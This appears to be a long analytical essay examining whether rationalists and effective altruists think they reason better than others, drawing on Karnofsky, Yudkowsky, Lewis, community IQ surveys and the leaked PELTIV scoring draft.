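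Karnofsky also explained why the belief would do harm even if no outsider ever noticed it. An organisation that thinks it reasons better than other people will tend to blame their reasoning for its failure to persuade them, when it should re-examine its own arguments. It will hire people who share its assumptions, listen mostly to them, and trust untested theories. He thought several of these problems were already visible at the institute. His standard is open to dispute, since a good reasoner may be unlucky or care little for money. He was also judging a small organisation and its supporters as they were in 2012. He showed that evidence of superior rationality was lacking, but not that the staff reasoned badly.

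Thirteen years later, the rationalist Brennan (2025) described in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* how the same belief had affected some of the people who joined. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with groups on the edge of the community, some of which had gone badly wrong. The latter included the Zizians, a group linked to six violent deaths, and Leverage Research, where researchers trying to develop a complete theory of psychology ended up blaming their conflicts on demons.

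Brennan traces part of the trouble to an implied promise in the Sequences that Yudkowsky has worked out an art of better thinking, and that whoever learns it will become brilliant, successful and one of the few who shape humanity's future. Brennan says this is untrue, and that the community has no mental tricks beyond those in an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook.

A reader who believes the promise also learns that experts are often wrong. They try to do better alone, find it hard, and look for someone who seems to have managed it. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew people in both groups, told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." The community also admires people who act on their conclusions, even when the action is strange or breaks a rule. Someone who has stopped relying on both ordinary experts and their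 own judgement then has nothing to stop them from acting on a leader's mistake.

This account plausibly explains how a few groups failed, but it cannot show how often the belief leads to failure. Brennan started from groups that had gone wrong, counted perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, and had no figures for comparable subcultures. Many people read the same essays and went on to ordinary jobs. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, and that their dysfunction is just more interesting. Brennan considers the community as a whole "remarkably functional" and found that groups did well when they had something outside themselves to get right, such as learning to program.

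The account helps explain why insiders complain that the same people are both arrogant and deferential. A member may have a low opinion of their own judgement and a very high one of the group's. Alex Turner, one of McLean's interviewees, complained of "hero worship" towards the field's leading thinkers. An effective altruist writing on the movement's forum worried that its habits of speech teach people to keep themselves small and to feel they need permission to think about important questions. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the biggest flaws of the effective altruism community?* (2020), a collection of anonymous answers from people whose work the charity respected, one contributor wanted many more members to form their own views. Such people might rate their own intelligence modestly in a survey, so detecting their confidence in the group would require asking whom they trust over a professor.

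### Experience, apprenticeship and peer review

The fullest argument that effective altruists trust themselves too much appeared on the EA Forum after the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors. The writer, a doctoral student in AI safety at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% and admired the Sequences and most of the movement's philosophy. But he saw a "rot" in how the movement answered practical questions about people and institutions, such as whom to hire or how to establish what is true.

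He started from the principle that if many people are trying nearly as hard as you to answer a question, their consensus is more likely to be right than you are. Millions of people have tried to work out how to run organisations. Companies that hire badly tend to lose to companies that hire well, and the survivors value experience. He concluded that effective altruists should too. He complained that a friend who was looking for a personal assistant for his boss wanted someone who shared the boss's philosophy, and never thought of seeking someone with twenty years in the job. He applied the same reasoning to peer review, which nearly every academic discipline has adopted, and thought votes and comments on a forum were no substitute for it. He believed that FTX's fraud would probably not have happened with "grown-ups" among its senior officers.

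One reader replied that Ken Lay and Jeff Skilling, who ran the energy company Enron, were very experienced and still committed fraud. The same reader had once advertised for a copywriter at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. About 20 applicants, a tenth of the total, had good track records, and the job went to an experienced professional from outside the movement. But the centre had a secure budget and could offer competitive pay. A small charity with neither may hire an enthusiastic graduate because nobody better applied, even if it values experience.

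Another reader objected that the popularity of peer review is weaker evidence of its quality than the popularity of experienced staff is of theirs. Peer review may have spread because it works, or because it is hard to replace once everyone's career depends on it. Competition gives companies a reason to drop a bad supplier, but no similar pressure forces a discipline to drop a bad way of checking papers. The student replied by asking what the alternative was, and suggested that anyone who had one should test it to the standard of a good economics journal.

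The hardest objection for him was that the warning about AI began outside peer review, among people who ignored conventional opinion. He replied that researchers should investigate a claim that would matter greatly if true, but governments and funders should not act on it until it has survived expert review. Under this rule, the early rationalists could have done their work but would have had little influence until academics agreed. Whether that delay would be harmful depends on how soon the danger arrives, and a reader pointed out that people who expect advanced AI within a few years may think they cannot wait that long.

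The student also offered his own treatment as evidence. He had published a proof that a certain kind of highly capable agent would not try to kill everyone, and the community had hardly discussed it. A researcher who had put some of the student's other work on a syllabus replied that the proof's assumptions were too strong for the result to be very useful, and called it an example of how writing for reviewers can go wrong. The two disagreed about what the proof assumed, but the researcher conceded that very few people in the community had the background to read it.

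One committed member agreed with him, writing that the sentiment "we are smarter than everyone and therefore we distrust non-EA sources" seemed pervasive in effective altruism and was possibly the worst thing about it. The member admitted to feeling this way too, but considered a milder version reasonable, that the movement has an edge in some fields and other people have one elsewhere.

A confession like that is less striking in these communities than it would be in most organisations, where people who call their colleagues arrogant can expect trouble. Han calls rationalists "masochists who love self-criticism", and an effective altruist once complained that the forum's members had voted up a badly flawed critique because they are too enthusiastic about anyone who criticises them. A hospital that urges its staff to report every error will record more errors than one that punishes them for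 reporting, and may well be safer. The number of such complaints is therefore weak evidence of whether these communities are more arrogant than a university department or a bank. The complaints that deserve most weight include details a stranger could check, such as who got a job, or what a member had read before dismissing the scientists who study Alzheimer's.

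## The case for the defence

Scott Alexander argues that members have accused one another of overconfidence for years, so an outsider who accuses them of it is telling them nothing new. Other defenders argue that it is sometimes right to disagree with experts, or that a speaker's arrogance has little to do with whether he is correct.

### A stereotype out of date

Alexander opened *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017) by arguing that economists already know the common complaints about them, such as that they think people are perfectly rational or that they failed to predict the housing crash. He suspects that younger economists made most of these complaints against their elders before the public picked them up. As a psychiatrist, he often hears that his field blames everything on people's mothers, a charge he considers about forty years out of date.

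He thinks the usual complaints about rationalists are similar. They were fair criticisms of some earlier movements that tried to remake society along rational lines, and he admits that the early days of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong "had a lot of this". The skulls stand for the people who failed in earlier attempts, and he says rationalists know about those failures and try to do the opposite.

As evidence, he says that members prefer to be called "aspiring rationalists", and that many publish lists of their past mistakes or keep accounts through which anyone can criticise them anonymously. In a community survey, about 20% of respondents over 30 had PhDs. Members also respect "Chesterton's fence", the principle that nobody should remove an old institution before finding out why it is there. He hopes that this constant checking gives rationalists "at least a tiny bit of a leg up".

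A PhD is weak evidence of respect for experts in other fields, because someone can respect expertise in chemistry and still dismiss Alzheimer's researchers. A reader also complained that Alexander was arguing against a straw man. He replied that rationalists do get this sort of criticism, including a picture of Spock. This is a fair answer to such critics, but not to Karnofsky, who had asked for evidence that rationalists reason better than others.

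Another reader distinguished between the faults rationalists have discussed and those they have stopped committing. Alexander allows for this too, saying that some of their mistakes may be like Hofstadter's law, which holds that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. Overconfidence could easily be one of these mistakes. His defence is also dated, since McLean's interviewees were still complaining about insularity six years later.

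### What the habits of humility can show

Rationalists and effective altruists have several habits that are meant to keep them honest. They state probabilities in public. Many of their posts open with an "epistemic status", a note on how sure the writer is and how much work went into the post. Some writers keep lists of their mistakes, and some bet money on their beliefs.

*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) is an example of the first two habits. Garfinkel warned effective altruists not to rely too heavily on Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. He also told them that he had picked examples unfavourable to Yudkowsky, had not fully read some of the works he was summarising, and saw roughly a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He afterwards wrote that he would state his claim about the speed of AI progress more clearly,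 and would add caveats to another example or drop it.

Readers could therefore judge how far to trust him, which they can't do with a writer who hides his doubts. But a single forecast of 50% scores the same whatever happens, and it takes many forecasts to show whether someone is well calibrated. Nobody can usefully score an estimate of human extinction. Even someone who gives a sincere probability may not have examined the framework behind it, as Rao objected. A writer can also put "low confidence" at the top of a post and then argue as if certain, or use the label as an excuse for not doing the reading.

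Publishing a list of one's mistakes is riskier, because opponents can quote it. It shows that the writer can admit error, but the writer chooses which errors to include. Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. But Garfinkel says that Yudkowsky's writing about those years mostly explains why he took so long to worry about AI, and does not address his failed technology forecasts.

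Bets are harder to fake. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky describes betting $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson. They had already searched 90% of the range of masses it could have. Yudkowsky had read attacks on string theory and doubted that physicists' predictions deserved starting odds better than nine to one. If the particle was equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the failed search would have cut those odds to 0.9 to one, slightly worse than even. Physicists found the particle in the remaining 10%. Yudkowsky paid up, decided he had underrated physicists, and made no more bets like it.

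The bet showed him that one of his beliefs about experts was wrong, and he dropped it. It does not show that he was humble when he made it, since people who overrate themselves are among the most willing to bet against physicists. Nor do any of these habits show how members rank themselves against other people, because someone could practise all of them and still look down on everyone who doesn't.

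### When experts have no reason to be right

*Inadequate Equilibria* is about when an amateur may reasonably disagree with an expert institution. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky says amateurs should trust their own judgement least in the stock market. Investment firms pay physicists large sums to find mispriced shares, the results come in quickly, and anyone who finds an error can profit from it through trades that also correct it. An amateur who thinks he has spotted a bargain that all these people missed is probably wrong.

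That conclusion holds only if someone gains from being right and is free to act on it. Otherwise, an error can last for years even though many people know about it. *Notes on Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a reader's summary, lists the book's three main causes of such failures. The people who decide may not benefit from deciding well. One side may know something the other cannot check, as when only the seller knows that a used car is a bad one. Or a change may benefit everyone, but only if they all make it together.

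Yudkowsky's main example was the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. Outsiders could not overrule them, and could not profit from knowing better because share prices already reflected the bad policy. The bank's expertise was therefore only weak evidence that its policy was good, though its poor incentives did not show that the policy was bad. He had to judge the policy itself, and did so by following economists who criticised the bank and whose earlier predictions he had seen come true. The last step in his method is to check the result and change the judgement if it was wrong.

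He applied the same reasoning to his wife's seasonal depression, which the usual small light box had not relieved. He found no published study of much brighter light and saw no reason to assume that a researcher must have tried it, so he tested it cheaply himself, with 130 bulbs that cost about $600. Her symptoms mostly cleared up in the first winter and partly in the second. A trial on one person proves little, and he said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for others.

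Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, accepted Yudkowsky's main point that an outsider can be right where bad incentives keep an institution from doing what even its own experts know to be sensible. He cited the Bank of Japan as an example.

The example now looks weak. The bank later began to create money on a huge scale, and Yudkowsky reported that the economy then grew by 2.3%. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* challenged his account, and one reader concluded from its analysis that the bank had never loosened its policy enough to test his advice. The general argument survives, because a bank with poor incentives can still make mistakes. But the book has lost much of its evidence for the claim that sounds arrogant, which is that a well-read amateur can recognise such mistakes.

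Yudkowsky thinks criticising institutions sounds arrogant partly because people mistake claims about how systems work for claims about who ranks higher. He once explained that MIRI was funded by individual donations and could therefore do long-term research without competing for space in journals. He says his listeners took him to mean that MIRI was better than academia. He has a point, since academics themselves complain about the pressure to publish. But he was also trusting himself to judge which institutions were failing, and his listeners could reasonably hear that as a claim about his own judgement.

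### Two engineers and a bridge

The day after Yudkowsky's first chapter appeared on the EA Forum, Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argued nearly the opposite on the same site. Lewis, who was then studying catastrophic biological risks, held that your own conviction should count for no more than that of any other equally reliable person. In practice, he thought you should believe what the relevant experts agree on and have little confidence in any answer when they disagree.

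Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Paul, have read the same inspection reports on an old bridge. Ruth thinks it has a 90% chance of passing a load test, and Paul thinks 30%. They have talked it over, and neither has changed their estimate.

Lewis would have both of them move their forecasts to about 60%. If they are equally good judges, Paul is no more likely to have missed something than Ruth is. Scoring the forecasts shows what they gain by moving. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and each forecast's score is the square of its difference from the result, so a lower score is better.

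| Forecast | Score if the bridge passes | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Paul, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Average of their two scores | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Both at 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Whatever happens to the bridge, a forecast of 60% scores better than the average of Ruth's and Paul's scores, but never better than whichever of them was closer. Anyone who knew in advance which engineer was the better judge should therefore follow that one.

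Yudkowsky thinks two people with the same information may not be equally good at using it, and that you can sometimes know who is better. He would not have Ruth move to 60% merely because Paul disagrees. She should first find out which part of the bridge reports they read differently, then consider how reliable each of them has been. If Paul is usually right when she is confident and he is not, she should move a long way towards him, perhaps past 60%. If he fails every bridge because nobody ever blames him for caution, she may stay close to 90%. Yudkowsky says he became reluctant to disagree with his colleague Anna Salamon after she advised against a lesson he was writing and the lesson failed.

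Lewis worries that Ruth will always find some reason to think Paul is the worse judge, and that Paul will do the same with her. He notes that most cranks can explain why the experts are against them. Showing that experts are biased does not show that amateurs are better judges, because amateurs may have the same bias and lack the experts' knowledge. Drug companies have bad incentives, but it is still easier to get good results for a drug that works. Even contrarians admired for their judgement seem to him to be wrong more than half the time, though they do better than chance.

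Few philosophers who study disagreement are as modest as Lewis, so by his own rule he should defer to them and give up the rule. Daoust, a philosopher, reports that many of them think people must regard their own standards as among the most reliable available, since anyone who knew of better ones ought to switch. Lewis exempts the rule from itself and admits that this is inelegant. It can also be hard to tell who the experts are. If asked in the early 1940s whether a bomb could be vastly more powerful than any yet made, most specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists building one would have said yes.

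*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that if you gave up every conclusion you could not prove to your opponent's satisfaction, you would have almost no beliefs left, because some philosophers doubt even that the outside world exists. This is an objection to giving everyone's opinion equal weight, but Lewis gives more weight to people who know more.

Modesty can also harm a group's judgement. Suppose a third engineer, Nina, reads the reports and independently estimates 30%. The average of the three independent estimates is 50%. But if Paul has already moved to 60% out of respect for Ruth and tells Nina only his new figure, she will get 60% when she averages it with Ruth's estimate and her own, because she has counted part of Ruth's opinion twice. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another, and found that the more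 each person relied on the average so far, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

Lewis's solution is to keep two numbers. Paul can say that the bridge has a 30% chance on his own reasoning, so that others can use his judgement, while he acts on 60%. Some members already did this, calling the first number an "impression" and the second a "belief". Another comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* traces the habit to a discussion that the software developer Hal Finney started in 2008. Someone who keeps both numbers can argue hard for an unpopular view without being sure that everyone else is wrong.

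### How often to disagree

The two camps disagree less about how often to challenge accepted views than their theories suggest. Yudkowsky thinks a person might, after years of work, substantially improve on civilisation's knowledge of some subject at most twice in a lifetime. He thinks a few people will do it more often, but that anyone who counts more than ten such occasions is a crackpot. About once a year, the same person might find a solution for their own use that is better than the usual options, as he tried to do with the light bulbs.

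An EA Forum contributor who thinks effective altruists disagree with experts far too readily recommends something similar, called disciplined iconoclasm. The contributor also uses the example of the stock market, which is often wrong but very hard to beat. Experts make mistakes but also have ways of finding them, so the contributor thinks dissenters should ask whether they can correct a mistake that experts would otherwise miss, without adding new ones. That takes so much research that the contributor considers it an achievement to get even one to three unpopular things right, and would rather see people do it through journals and conferences than by setting up a rival to academia. One reader replied that most of the ten most-published researchers on global catastrophes already have some connection with effective altruism. The contributor answered that such papers usually assume some probability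 of human-level AI, and that the technical obstacles to building it also need academic scrutiny.

Yudkowsky and the contributor disagree mainly about taking sides in other people's disputes. Yudkowsky thinks an informed amateur can do this often, and compares it to picking the winner of a fifty-kilometre race, which is much easier than winning it. The contributor would count each choice as another bet that needs its own research. Someone can side with a minority of economists after following their argument for a year without dismissing economics, but someone who sides with minorities in ten fields after reading a blog about each is probably dismissing most of those fields.

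Lewis, a member of the community himself, wrote of complaints that rationalists and effective altruists are arrogant, "They've got a point." He described people who announced that they had solved a famous problem and then turned out to be shaky on the basics. He also thought members deferred far too much to a few leaders, and hoped that if they were really modest, they would at least choose better people to follow.

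### When the speaker's character is evidence

A defender can also grant that some of these people are arrogant but deny that this makes them wrong. This does not answer someone who objects to being patronised, but it matters to anyone trying to decide whether AI is dangerous. MIRI used a version of this argument against Cegłowski, and Yudkowsky had worked out the logic ten years earlier in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007).

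He imagined a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims should trust the geologist much more. But if both then present full and equally good technical arguments, and the listener can follow them and check the references, the geologist has at best a slight advantage.

Yudkowsky explained this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. If all you know is that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Expert opinion works in a similar way. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and the evidence persuades experts. An expert's belief is therefore a clue to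 evidence you have not seen, and once you have the whole argument you no longer need the clue:

P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

The same goes for a speaker's faults. If a conceited mathematician's proof passes a computer proof checker, his conceit is irrelevant.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that a good authority is more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and that some steps in an argument rest on intuitions that take decades to acquire. A reader added that people seldom present more than a fraction of what convinced them. Another pointed out in 2024 that audiences often think they can follow a technical argument when they can't, which helps persuasive cranks. Yudkowsky also advised people not to check the evidence on global warming for themselves, because there is too much of it.

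The case for an AI catastrophe is more like the case for global warming than like a proof. It draws on several disciplines and on guesses about machines not yet built. Most listeners have to take part of it on trust, and for that part the speaker's character is relevant evidence. They need to know whether his confidence matches how often he is right, and whether he would disclose evidence against his view. If he has been right only 60% of the time when he claimed to be 90% sure, they should treat his next claim of 90% certainty as roughly 60%. Bad manners or boasting about his IQ matter only if they accompany faults like these, which a gentle speaker may also have.

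Garfinkel wrote about Yudkowsky's forecasts because newcomers to the field were adopting Yudkowsky's estimate on trust, and so had reason to ask how his earlier predictions had turned out. Garfinkel was questioning Yudkowsky's record, not his manners, and still urged newcomers to read his arguments. Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had seen the danger long before most people, and that anyone who breaks new ground will get things wrong. Another replied that a thinker can be unusually original without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read him on AI, but it gives newcomers who have not read him no special reason to adopt his estimate.

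## Whether members do rate themselves above others

Rationalists probably do score well on intelligence tests, though not as well as they report. Good scores justify a high opinion of one's own ability, but critics say that members' opinions of themselves are higher than their scores justify. The evidence for that claim is much weaker, and consists mainly of answers to voluntary surveys and one leaked draft in which some effective altruists planned to score other people.

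### What LessWrong's readers say they scored

LessWrong's readers have reported their IQs in surveys since 2009. The average was about 146 in 2009, 140 in 2011 and just under 139 in 2012. Test makers set the population average at 100, and about one person in 200 reaches 138. One member took the figures seriously enough to calculate that the average was falling by about two points a year. Others ridiculed them, and the organiser of the recent surveys lists them under the heading "Numbers Which Attempt To Measure Intellect".

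The 2023 and 2024 surveys also asked for scores on the SAT and ACT, the US college admission exams. The table gives the average scores and the number of people who answered each question.

| Survey | Respondents | IQ | SAT out of 1,600 | SAT out of 2,400 | ACT out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 558 | 135.4 (137 people) | 1,499 (131) | 2,239 (61) | 33.1 (80) |
| 2024 | 279 | 137.4 (66) | 1,493 (73) | 2,258 (34) | 33.4 (41) |

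Only about a quarter of respondents gave an IQ in either year. That matters because people with high scores may be readier to report them. Suppose 1,000 people take a survey. Half of them have an average IQ of 135 and the other half an average of 115, so the true average is 125. If 40% of the first half and 10% of the second half answer the question, the survey collects 200 scores from the first group and 50 from the second:

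(200 × 135 + 50 × 115) / 250 = 131

The reported average is six points too high even though nobody lied, and a reader with only the 250 answers could not detect the error. The 25% response rate in this example is about the same as LessWrong's.

Selective reporting is less of a problem for the exam scores. In 2024, 135 respondents lived in the United States, and the survey collected 107 SAT scores across two scoring scales. If nearly all of those came from Americans who each gave one score, almost four in five Americans answered. A member calculated that 63% of respondents to an early survey had given an IQ, SAT or ACT score. The three kinds of score implied similar average IQs, although different people had supplied them. This is only somewhat reassuring, because people who did well on one test may be more inclined to report any test.

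The number of readers who ignore the survey is also unknown. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) covers 1,195 responses, but its answer on the total number of members is "I don't know". By 2024 the number of responses had fallen to 279, which the organiser blamed partly on a busy December.

The answers about education are less striking than those about IQ. In 2024, about 70% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, and about 9% had a PhD. The rest had no bachelor's degree, partly because many were still students. LessWrong's readers are well educated for their age, but a university department would have a much higher share of PhDs.

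### Why the reported scores are too high

Scott Alexander tried to explain such high averages in *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*. He compared LessWrong's 2014 survey, in which the average reported IQ was 138, with a 2023 survey by Spencer Greenberg's project Clearer Thinking, in which it was 130. The second figure was implausibly high because about half of the 3,700 participants were crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay and should have roughly average IQs. Most of the rest had come through Greenberg's social media.

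Clearer Thinking had also given its participants a set of cognitive tests. Greenberg used their level of education to estimate how the average American would have scored, and on that scale his participants averaged 110. Those who reported a past IQ score claimed an average of 131 but tested at 114. People who claimed higher scores tended to test higher, with a correlation of 0.54, but the correlation disappeared among those who claimed more than 140.

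Alexander also found the non-response problem in these results. Participants who remembered their SAT score tested at 116, while those who had taken the exam but forgotten their score tested at 104. Either cleverer people remember scores better, or people who did well make more effort to remember them.

LessWrong's average SAT score in 2014 was 1,446, which better conversion tables equate to an IQ of 132. A popular online table converts it to 140, which had seemed to confirm the group's IQ average. That conversion relies on the assumption that someone who beats 99% of people on the SAT would also beat 99% on an IQ test. The two tests correlate at only about 0.8, so a group whose SAT scores are the equivalent of 40 IQ points above average should score about 32 points above average on an IQ test.

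After weighing the three kinds of evidence, Alexander guessed that the real average IQ was about 128, which about one person in 30 reaches. He admitted estimating part of this by eye. Scaling scores by education also underestimates clever people who never finished a degree, and he thought the internet was full of them.

There was less reason to trust what LessWrong's own members reported. In an early survey, 121 people gave both an IQ and a score on Raven's test, which uses puzzles made of abstract patterns. The correlation between the two was only 0.2. It was 0.45 among members whose posts and comments had earned positive votes, and slightly negative among the rest.

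By Alexander's figures, LessWrong's readers overstated their IQ by about 10 points, reporting 138 rather than 128. Clearer Thinking's participants overstated theirs by nearly twice as much, reporting 130 rather than about 111. So rationalists do exaggerate their IQ, but these figures don't show that they do it more than other people who answer long online surveys. The comparison is rough, because the figure of 128 is a guess and people near the top of the scale have less room to exaggerate.

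Alexander blames bad tests for much of the excess. He thinks many of Clearer Thinking's participants had taken unreliable tests online, and that scores above 135 mean little even on respected tests. About 150 of LessWrong's respondents had named a respected test, and their average was 140, slightly higher than everyone else's. In 2024, a quarter of those who answered had taken their test before they turned 12, so some may be repeating an inaccurate childhood score in good faith.

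### From a high score to a high opinion

Suppose a survey respondent reports an IQ of 138 when his real IQ is 128. In a random group of 1,000 people, he would expect to come about fifth but would come about 33rd. He ranks himself too high, but he is right to think he would score higher than nearly everyone else. At a LessWrong meetup where the average really was 128, he would be ordinary. His answer to the IQ question would be the same whether he knew this or thought he was the cleverest person there.

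Answering a question about one's IQ is no more boastful than telling a doctor one's height. A score alone, whether high or low, is therefore not enough to tell whether someone is arrogant.

Members do seem to value intelligence highly. The 2024 survey asked how much they would pay for five extra points of IQ that reflected a real gain in ability. Of the 186 who answered, half said $20,000 or more, and a quarter said at least $100,000. But well-paid programmers elsewhere might say the same, since many of them solve problems for a living. The question was also one of four that formed a loop, which the organiser included to test whether people priced things consistently. Many did not. The payments were hypothetical too, so the answers are weak evidence of what anyone would really pay.

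The same survey asked members how comfortable they were with several reasoning techniques, which is close to asking how well they think they reason. People who had attended a workshop by the Center for Applied Rationality said they were more comfortable with at least one technique, a method of working out which goals an action serves. The organiser warned readers not to trust the result, because only about a dozen respondents were in the relevant group and asking about comfort is "basically measuring a vibe". A reader added that people who already felt comfortable may have been more likely to sign up for a workshop.

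Surveys are still useful for checking impressions formed from online arguments. In *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), Alexander wrote that his blog's comment section always seemed full of people demanding tougher punishment for criminals. But 86% of the readers who took the survey wanted no jail time for a first offence of shoplifting. Outsiders who rely on the most combative commenters to judge how highly rationalists think of themselves could be just as wrong about the thousands who never comment.

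### A draft that gave points for IQ

In 2019 someone leaked a document from the Centre for Effective Altruism to Carla Zoe Cremer, who later co-wrote a critique of research on existential risk. She described it in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Vox, 2023). Some of the Centre's leaders were testing a measure called PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"). Staff were to score people who attended the movement's conferences and enter them in a "database for tracking leads". The Centre would share the list with 80,000 Hours, and staff would use it to find people likely to become highly dedicated to effective altruism.

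The draft had one table for possible donors and another for people who might work for the movement. The qualities that counted included IQ, integrity, strategic judgement, conscientiousness, self-direction and being "value-aligned", which roughly means sharing the movement's aims. In a table that its author had labelled "crappy" and "uncalibrated", candidates could earn points for IQ only above 120, a level that about one person in eleven reaches, and someone with an IQ of 100 lost points. Candidates who worked on global poverty or climate change got low values, and those who worked on AI or for effective altruist organisations got the highest.

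The draft used real people, some of whom Cremer knew, as test cases and gave them a dollar value. Thirteen points equalled 1,000 "pledge equivalents" or three million "aligned dollars", so one point was worth about $230,000.

When Cremer confronted the person who had started the project, he told her that the measure had been scrapped. She asked for transparency and a public apology, and he agreed that the community should know about the experiment. According to Cremer, nobody ever told the community. She thinks other measures, such as counting "highly engaged" effective altruists, replaced PELTIV. Her account includes no statement from the Centre itself, so the evidence that it dropped the idea is what this one man told her.

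Griffes (2023) posted the article on the EA Forum as *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, and a member asked the Centre in the thread who had been in charge at the time, what information it now collected and whether its leaders still held the views in the draft. In the most popular reply, another member pointed out that companies and charities commonly keep databases like this one. Greenpeace, for example, might record that a teenager who signed a petition has little money now but could give later. The questioner doubted that such databases usually include IQ, and asked whether people would be happy if a staff member chatted to them briefly, wrote down "IQ 100" and they lost opportunities as a result. One anonymous member said yes, because they had joined to give opportunities rather than get them. Another called measuring IQ a stupid idea, but said anyone who insisted on it should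 at least use a proper test.

Both sides have a point. Any organisation with few jobs has to choose between people, and testing applicants for an ability, as a fire service tests strength, does not imply contempt for those who lack it. But fire service applicants know they are being tested, while people at a conference would not have known that staff were guessing their IQ. A guess based on a short conversation may also depend heavily on accent, confidence or an Oxford degree, and some members feared that race could affect it too.

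PELTIV is good evidence of what its drafters thought, because they were writing for colleagues and had no reason to sound modest. At least some of them thought intelligence was a large part of what a person could contribute, though integrity and conscientiousness also earned points. The low marks for poverty work reflect the drafters' priorities, and a member who knew people working on AI said those people did not think colleagues in other causes were less clever. The drafters did not score themselves in the document. It is also not evidence of how many other effective altruists would have approved of it, and the reaction on the forum suggests that many would not have.

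### Whether the movement claims to reason better

In a broader argument about belief superiority, Cremer said that people who try to do more good on ever bigger problems will also do more harm when they are wrong, so they need to be better than others at knowing what works. She thinks the basic idea of effective altruism therefore includes a promise of better ways of finding things out. She did not think members kept this promise. She described them as smart but inexperienced young people with little real expertise, who often deferred to the movement's leaders for fear of sounding stupid.

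Griffes agreed with her about the promise, arguing that the whole project assumes effective altruists can work things out better than established institutions can. Jan Kulveit, another member, replied that they make no such claim about, for instance, share prices, because thousands of competent people already study them. In his view, they claim only that humanity neglects problems such as poverty and the risk of extinction. Another reader agreed that the point is to do what existing institutions leave undone, not to outperform them.

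Kulveit's more modest version lets someone respect experts while thinking too few of them work on the right problem, but it still involves a comparison. A donor who says governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics may trust their epidemiologists completely, but she still thinks her priorities are better than the governments'. She may well be right. Campaigners of every kind believe the same about their own causes, so this belief distinguishes effective altruists only if they hold it about many more subjects or think their method entitles them to it.

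### How members see their colleagues

Berg and colleagues provide indirect evidence in their survey, which found that alignment researchers overestimate how much their colleagues value intelligence. Their organisation, AE Studio, also surveyed about 250 active effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer write-up covering both groups, gives the factor of about 2.5 for the effective altruists and reports a smaller effect among alignment researchers. The two write-ups therefore differ on the size of the error among alignment researchers, but both report an overestimate.

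The sample also has problems. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible participant, and one respondent admitted filling in the survey for the donation while doubting that they counted as an alignment researcher. A researcher with data from the much larger EA Survey disputed another of the findings, that active effective altruists considered AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. AI risk was one of the top two causes among the hundreds of EA Survey respondents who worked in the movement. The two surveys worded their questions differently, but AE Studio may also have reached an unusual set of people, whose views on intelligence may be unusual too.

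Berg and colleagues also gave the alignment researchers a standard personality questionnaire. The researchers scored above the general population on openness, which includes readiness to engage with new ideas. High openness does not refute the charge of arrogance, because someone can love new ideas and still be sure that he judges them better than anyone else. The researchers scored even further above average on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel other negative emotions. This does not fit the picture of a smug elite very well, but it does not rule it out, because people can be anxious about the future of humanity without doubting their own intelligence.

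Published papers offer some evidence of how willing alignment researchers are to admit they could be wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study that checked ten alignment papers for signs of good scientific practice. Nine discussed their limitations or the remaining risks in some depth, but none cited an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication by another team. The sample was very small, Navaie coded the papers alone, and he coded none from other fields for comparison. Scientists also list limitations because reviewers expect it, so doing so is only slight evidence of humility.

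### A study that could settle the matter

Better evidence would come from asking the same questions of members and of outsiders similar in age, sex and occupation. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, by the organiser of LessWrong's surveys, compares Astral Codex Ten readers with the general public on other topics, using a large survey of Americans. That kind of comparison is not enough here, because LessWrong's members differ from the public in other ways. In its 2024 survey, more than 90% of respondents were male at birth, half were 31 or younger and more than half worked or studied in computing. If they turned out to be more confident than the average American, that might be because young male programmers are more confident, whether or not they belong to the community.

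The comparison group should therefore be people of the same age, sex, education and profession who do not belong to these communities. A second group, such as climate campaigners, would show whether the confidence comes from belonging to any movement with an urgent message. The organiser treats readers of Astral Codex Ten as a reasonable stand-in for rationalists, but in 2023 about a third of LessWrong's respondents said they were not part of that blog's community. Researchers would do better to sample rationalists, effective altruists and AI-safety researchers separately, drawing names at random from lists of forum accounts, conference guests and staff. They should then follow up with the people who do not reply.

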